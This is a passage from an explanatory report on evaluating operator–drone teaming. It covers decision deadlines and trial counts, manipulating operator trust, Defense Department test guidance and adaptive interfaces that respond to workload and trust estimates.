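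The slowest tenth of decisions matters more than the mean because only those decisions miss the deadline. Making the other nine tenths 2 seconds faster would lower display B's mean from 10.8 seconds to 9.0, but 30 decisions would still be late. Cutting the slowest tenth from 27 seconds to 21 would lower the mean by only 0.6 seconds but prevent every late decision.

Display B also does worse when the advice is wrong. Its users approve 21 of 30 unsafe drops, compared with 4 of 30 for display A. In the other 9 cases with display B, users open the evidence but do not answer in time, and the drone flies past without dropping its load. If the drone dropped its load unless the operator vetoed it, those 9 drops would go ahead too, and display B's users would stop none of the 30. A tester therefore has to use the same approval or veto rule as the real system.

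Averaging correct and wrong advice together would hide much of this. Users of display A decide correctly and in time in 288 of 300 cases (96%), and users of display B in 249 (83%). The gap looks moderate because nine in ten recommendations are correct. If an unsafe drop can injure someone and a missed one only requires a second pass, the tester should set a separate limit for each.

### How many trials a deadline needs

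Suppose at least 90% of responses must be on time. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester needs 29 independent trials with no late responses. If exactly 90% of responses were on time, the chance of 29 on-time responses in a row would be 0.9²⁹ = 0.047, just below 5%. With 28 trials, it would be 0.052.

In general, the number of trials n must satisfy

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(required share on time)

If no response is late, 59 trials are enough to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of responses are on time, and 299 are enough to show that at least 99% are. If the test allows one late response, showing that at least 90% are on time takes 46 trials, and the tester has to choose this plan beforehand instead of adding trials after a late response.

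A display that meets the 90% requirement can still fail this test, which allows no late responses in 29. If the display's true on-time rate is 95%, it has only a 23% chance of passing. At 99%, the chance is 75%. A display that fails may therefore still meet the requirement, but the test has not shown that it does.

Repeated trials by one operator are not independent, because someone who reads slowly or checks everything is likely to be slow each time. Suppose one operator in five is always late and the others never are, so 80% of responses are on time overall. If three operators complete ten trials each, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that all three are fast and all 30 responses are on time. With 30 operators and one trial each, the chance that all 30 responses are on time is about 0.1%.

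In the example, each operator receives wrong advice once, so display A's 30 decisions on wrong advice come from 30 people. None was late, which meets the 90% requirement for wrong advice. But the result applies only to similar operators under a similar task load. If all 30 operators took the same training course, they might share habits that other operators lack.

Repeated trials still add some information. A common approximation is

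effective number of trials = total trials / (1 + (trials per operator − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between responses by the same operator. With 300 trials, ten per operator and r = 0.3, the effective number is 300 / 3.7, or about 81. This works for estimating averages, but the rule for zero late responses is safer with one trial per person.

Testers can also use a clustered bootstrap to see how much the result varies. This method repeatedly draws operators from the data, each with all of their answers, rather than drawing single answers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an experiment on AI advice, used it because a person with generally low trust contributes more low-trust answers than others do.

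### Making operators distrust a machine

A display may work well until its users begin to doubt the machine, so testers need a way to induce distrust. They usually give some operators a less reliable machine, but this doesn't always make those operators distrust it.

*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 22 trained US Army drone operators, who had about six years of experience on average. In a 60-minute simulated mission, the operators controlled a drone's sensors while searching for an important target in a busy civilian area. They also tested an aid that reported armoured vehicles, and had to confirm or deny each report before it disappeared from the screen. The aid was 90% accurate for 11 operators and 70% accurate for the other 11.

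Neither of two trust questionnaires showed a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.77 and 0.82). Wilson and colleagues report a t-value of 3.0 for the first, which would be highly significant, but they probably meant 0.30, which fits the p-value.

Answers to some individual questions did differ. Operators with the 90% aid agreed more strongly that the system analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. This is weak evidence, because the questionnaires contain dozens of questions and answers to a few could differ by chance.

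Wilson and colleagues also report that accuracy affected trust most among the most tired operators, who took part after a working day of more than 12 hours. The study split 22 people into two accuracy groups and three levels of fatigue, which leaves fewer than four per combination on average, so this finding needs to be tested with more people.

The researchers had planned for 34 operators, but COVID-19 restrictions limited recruitment. Even the full sample would probably have been too small. They expected a difference of 1.0 standard deviations but found less than 0.2, which would take almost 400 people per group to detect reliably. The difference may have been small because the aid belonged to a secondary task, so its errors had little consequence for the operators.

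To change operators' trust in an aid, a tester could use a larger gap in reliability. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier experiments that compared aids with 100%, 80% and 60% reliability. Having the aid make its errors on easy targets should also help. The tester should confirm in a small trial that the chosen method changes trust before using scarce operators in the main test.

A system's reliability can change decision times directly, because rejecting wrong advice takes longer than accepting correct advice. To separate this effect from distrust, the tester can split the session into two parts. In the first, one group sees many errors and the other sees few. In the second, both groups receive identical recommendations, and the tester compares only these decisions. Afterwards, the tester has to tell operators that the errors were deliberate, or they may distrust their real equipment without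 reason.

### Measures for the whole team

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation that advises the government, published a framework for choosing measures in 2021. The framework, by Wojton and colleagues, separates a team's capability (what it is able to do), interaction (how its members work together) and performance (what it achieves). It lists measures for the human, the machine and the whole team. The table applies some of these to the supply drone.

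| | Capability | Interaction | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Are the roles clear, including who can cancel a drop? | Do tasks pass smoothly between operator and drone? | Do supplies arrive safely and on time? |
| Operator | Do they know the mission and the drone's limits? | Do they understand the situation and have capacity to spare? | Are their decisions correct and on time? |
| Drone | Can its camera see people in poor light? | Does it monitor its own condition and surroundings? | How often does it pick a bad site? |

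Wojton and colleagues warn that mission outcomes alone don't reveal a team's vulnerabilities. If an operator approves a drop without looking and the site happens to be empty, the mission succeeds, but the same habit could injure someone next time. Good individual results for the operator and the drone are not enough either, because each may be relying on the other to watch for people.

Some of the measures are hard to interpret because neither a higher nor a lower value is always better. Wojton and colleagues cite research finding that team performance improves with some intervention in a teammate's actions but suffers with too much. An operator who overrides the drone more often could be catching more errors or disrupting good work. Testers can use the framework to choose measures, but they still have to set the pass marks.

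### Official test guidance

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for the operational testing (testing in realistic conditions of use) of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Each test strategy must include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must also evaluate whether users can predict the system's actions and recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

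The manual lists response time and workload among its measures, but defines them as how quickly the system responds to inputs and how much work it can handle. A tester could therefore report both without timing an operator or asking how busy they were. The manual does call for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, but sets no limit on how long operators take to decide. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature.

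The department's 2025 guidebook, which covers earlier testing during development, is advisory. If an operator has to approve each action, it recommends testing whether the interface communicates recommendations well enough for the operator to make an informed decision. If the operator only supervises, testers should check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the operator, and whether the operator responds effectively. A test built only around alerts would miss failures that raise no alert, so testers need to add such failures themselves. The guidebook acknowledges that the department's measures of human-autonomy teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature".

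The Department of Defense guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) advises testing calibrated trust and human-machine teaming during development to avoid costly rework. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), nobody has yet developed a rating scale specifically for testing aircraft with AI systems, and existing pilot ratings also reflect the pilot's own skill and alertness.

The rules may soon change. The department, now called the Department of War, planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of 2026, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. In July 2026, *DoW Issuances* still listed the 2024 manual without amendments.

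### Interfaces that adapt to the operator

The tests described so far compare fixed displays. An adaptive interface changes while the operator is using it, in a repeating loop:

1. Sensors and logs record signals such as brain activity, gaze and response times.
2. A program uses these signals to estimate workload or trust.
3. The interface adjusts, for example by delaying a routine battery alert.
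4. The program measures again and decides whether to keep the change.

Adjusting automation to an operator's measured workload can work under test conditions. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) describes a realistic air-traffic control simulation in which controllers' brain signals triggered extra automation. This happened mostly when workload was high, and controllers had significantly less workload and performed better.

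*An Approach and Three-Dimension Taxonomy for Adaptive User Interfaces* (Kohn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a drone-swarm interface adjust for workload first, then situation awareness, then trust. An overloaded operator can't take in the extra information that the later steps add.

In one example, an operator with too many tasks distrusts the software that identifies targets. The interface first preselects the software's answer and postpones battery alerts and map updates. Once the operator's workload has fallen, it shows more detail about the target and what else it could be. Finally, it displays the software's confidence and known weaknesses, such as errors in rain.

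Kohn and colleagues rate each adjustment by how strongly it affects the operator and how much it disrupts their work. The ratings describe their own system, and they say the approach needs further validation. The most worrying feature of the approach is that the automation handles riskier decisions as workload rises, and an overloaded operator is less likely to notice when one is wrong.

### When the estimate is wrong

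Even a fairly accurate workload estimate can trigger many unnecessary interface changes. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025) cites earlier work that sorted workload into several levels with 83% accuracy. Suppose a simpler detector correctly classifies 83% of overloaded minutes and 83% of all others, and an operator is overloaded for 10 minutes in every 100. The detector will flag about 8 of the overloaded minutes and 15 of the other 90, so almost two thirds of the changes it triggers will come when the operator isn't overloaded.

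People also respond differently to the same task, so a threshold that suits one pilot may be wrong for another. In *Measuring aviator workload using EEG*, Feltman, Vogl and colleagues (2024) adjusted the workload for each of eight Army aviators to account for these differences.

The Army pilots' extra glances after forced handovers suggest that the adjustments themselves can add work. An unexpected handover is most dangerous when the operator gets a task back just before it needs a decision.

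Poor thresholds can make such handovers frequent. Suppose a task adds 20 points to the operator's workload, and the program takes it over when workload reaches 60 and returns it when workload falls below 50. Taking it over lowers workload to 40, so the program returns the task at once and workload climbs back to 60. A return threshold below 40 would break the cycle. The interface should also announce each handover and let the operator refuse or postpone it when safety allows.

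An interface that adapts correctly can still encourage complacency. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) tested cockpit guidance that changed with pilots' estimated cognitive load during preflight tasks. The guidance kept pilots' memory load at the best level more often than a checklist or randomly changing guidance did, but it had no such advantage on other measures of load. Pilots tended to finish faster, though not significantly, and made more errors. They liked the guidance, and the paper suggests that they may have become complacent.

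The random condition in that experiment is a useful control, since people may perform differently just because they believe an interface is responding to them. The flight-training paper recommends a similar sham condition, in which the changes look adaptive but follow a fixed or random order. Testers should also deliberately feed the program some wrong estimates and measure how long operators take to recover.

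An operator interface needs to be tested in more than one session. *You Cannot Optimize What You Cannot Measure* (2026) points out that an interface may work well after ten minutes but irritate its users by the third day. Tests over several days can show whether operators start to ignore alerts or regain trust after an error.

### Enough trust instead of as much as possible

Designers of adaptive interfaces also have to decide what level of trust to aim for. In the worked example, the display with the higher trust rating led to far more unsafe drops, so the highest possible level is a poor target. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose keeping trust sufficient for the task at hand, which they call "satisficing". They distinguish three kinds of response:

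- If people trust a capable robot too little, it can explain itself or show that it works.
- If a task is becoming too hard for the robot, a warning can lower trust in it.
- If the task requires more trust than the robot can earn, a person can take more control.

A slow rover mapping an empty building may need little supervision, but an unreliable drone flying near civilians should hand decisions back to a person. Webb and Hunt recommend agreeing before the mission on the conditions for changing the level of supervision, so that a handover doesn't come as a surprise.

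Webb and Hunt reject pop-up surveys during dangerous missions and would instead estimate trust from behaviour, body signals and communication. In their earlier experiment, 22 people each worked with two mobile robots. Changes in trust were correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. That measure could give early warning of a problem, but a person may also move differently because the route is blocked. They also suggest shorter decision times can reflect higher trust, although time pressure shortens them too.

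The proposal can also conflict with Kohn and colleagues' priorities. If an operator is overloaded and has good reason to distrust a drone, reducing workload means giving the drone more autonomy, but maintaining sufficient trust means giving it less. An interface that follows either rule alone could make the situation worse. A safer response is to reduce the demand on the operator, for example by having the drone circle, postponing other tasks or passing some drones to a second operator. These options have to be in place before the mission starts, and a test should include a situation in which the operator needs them.
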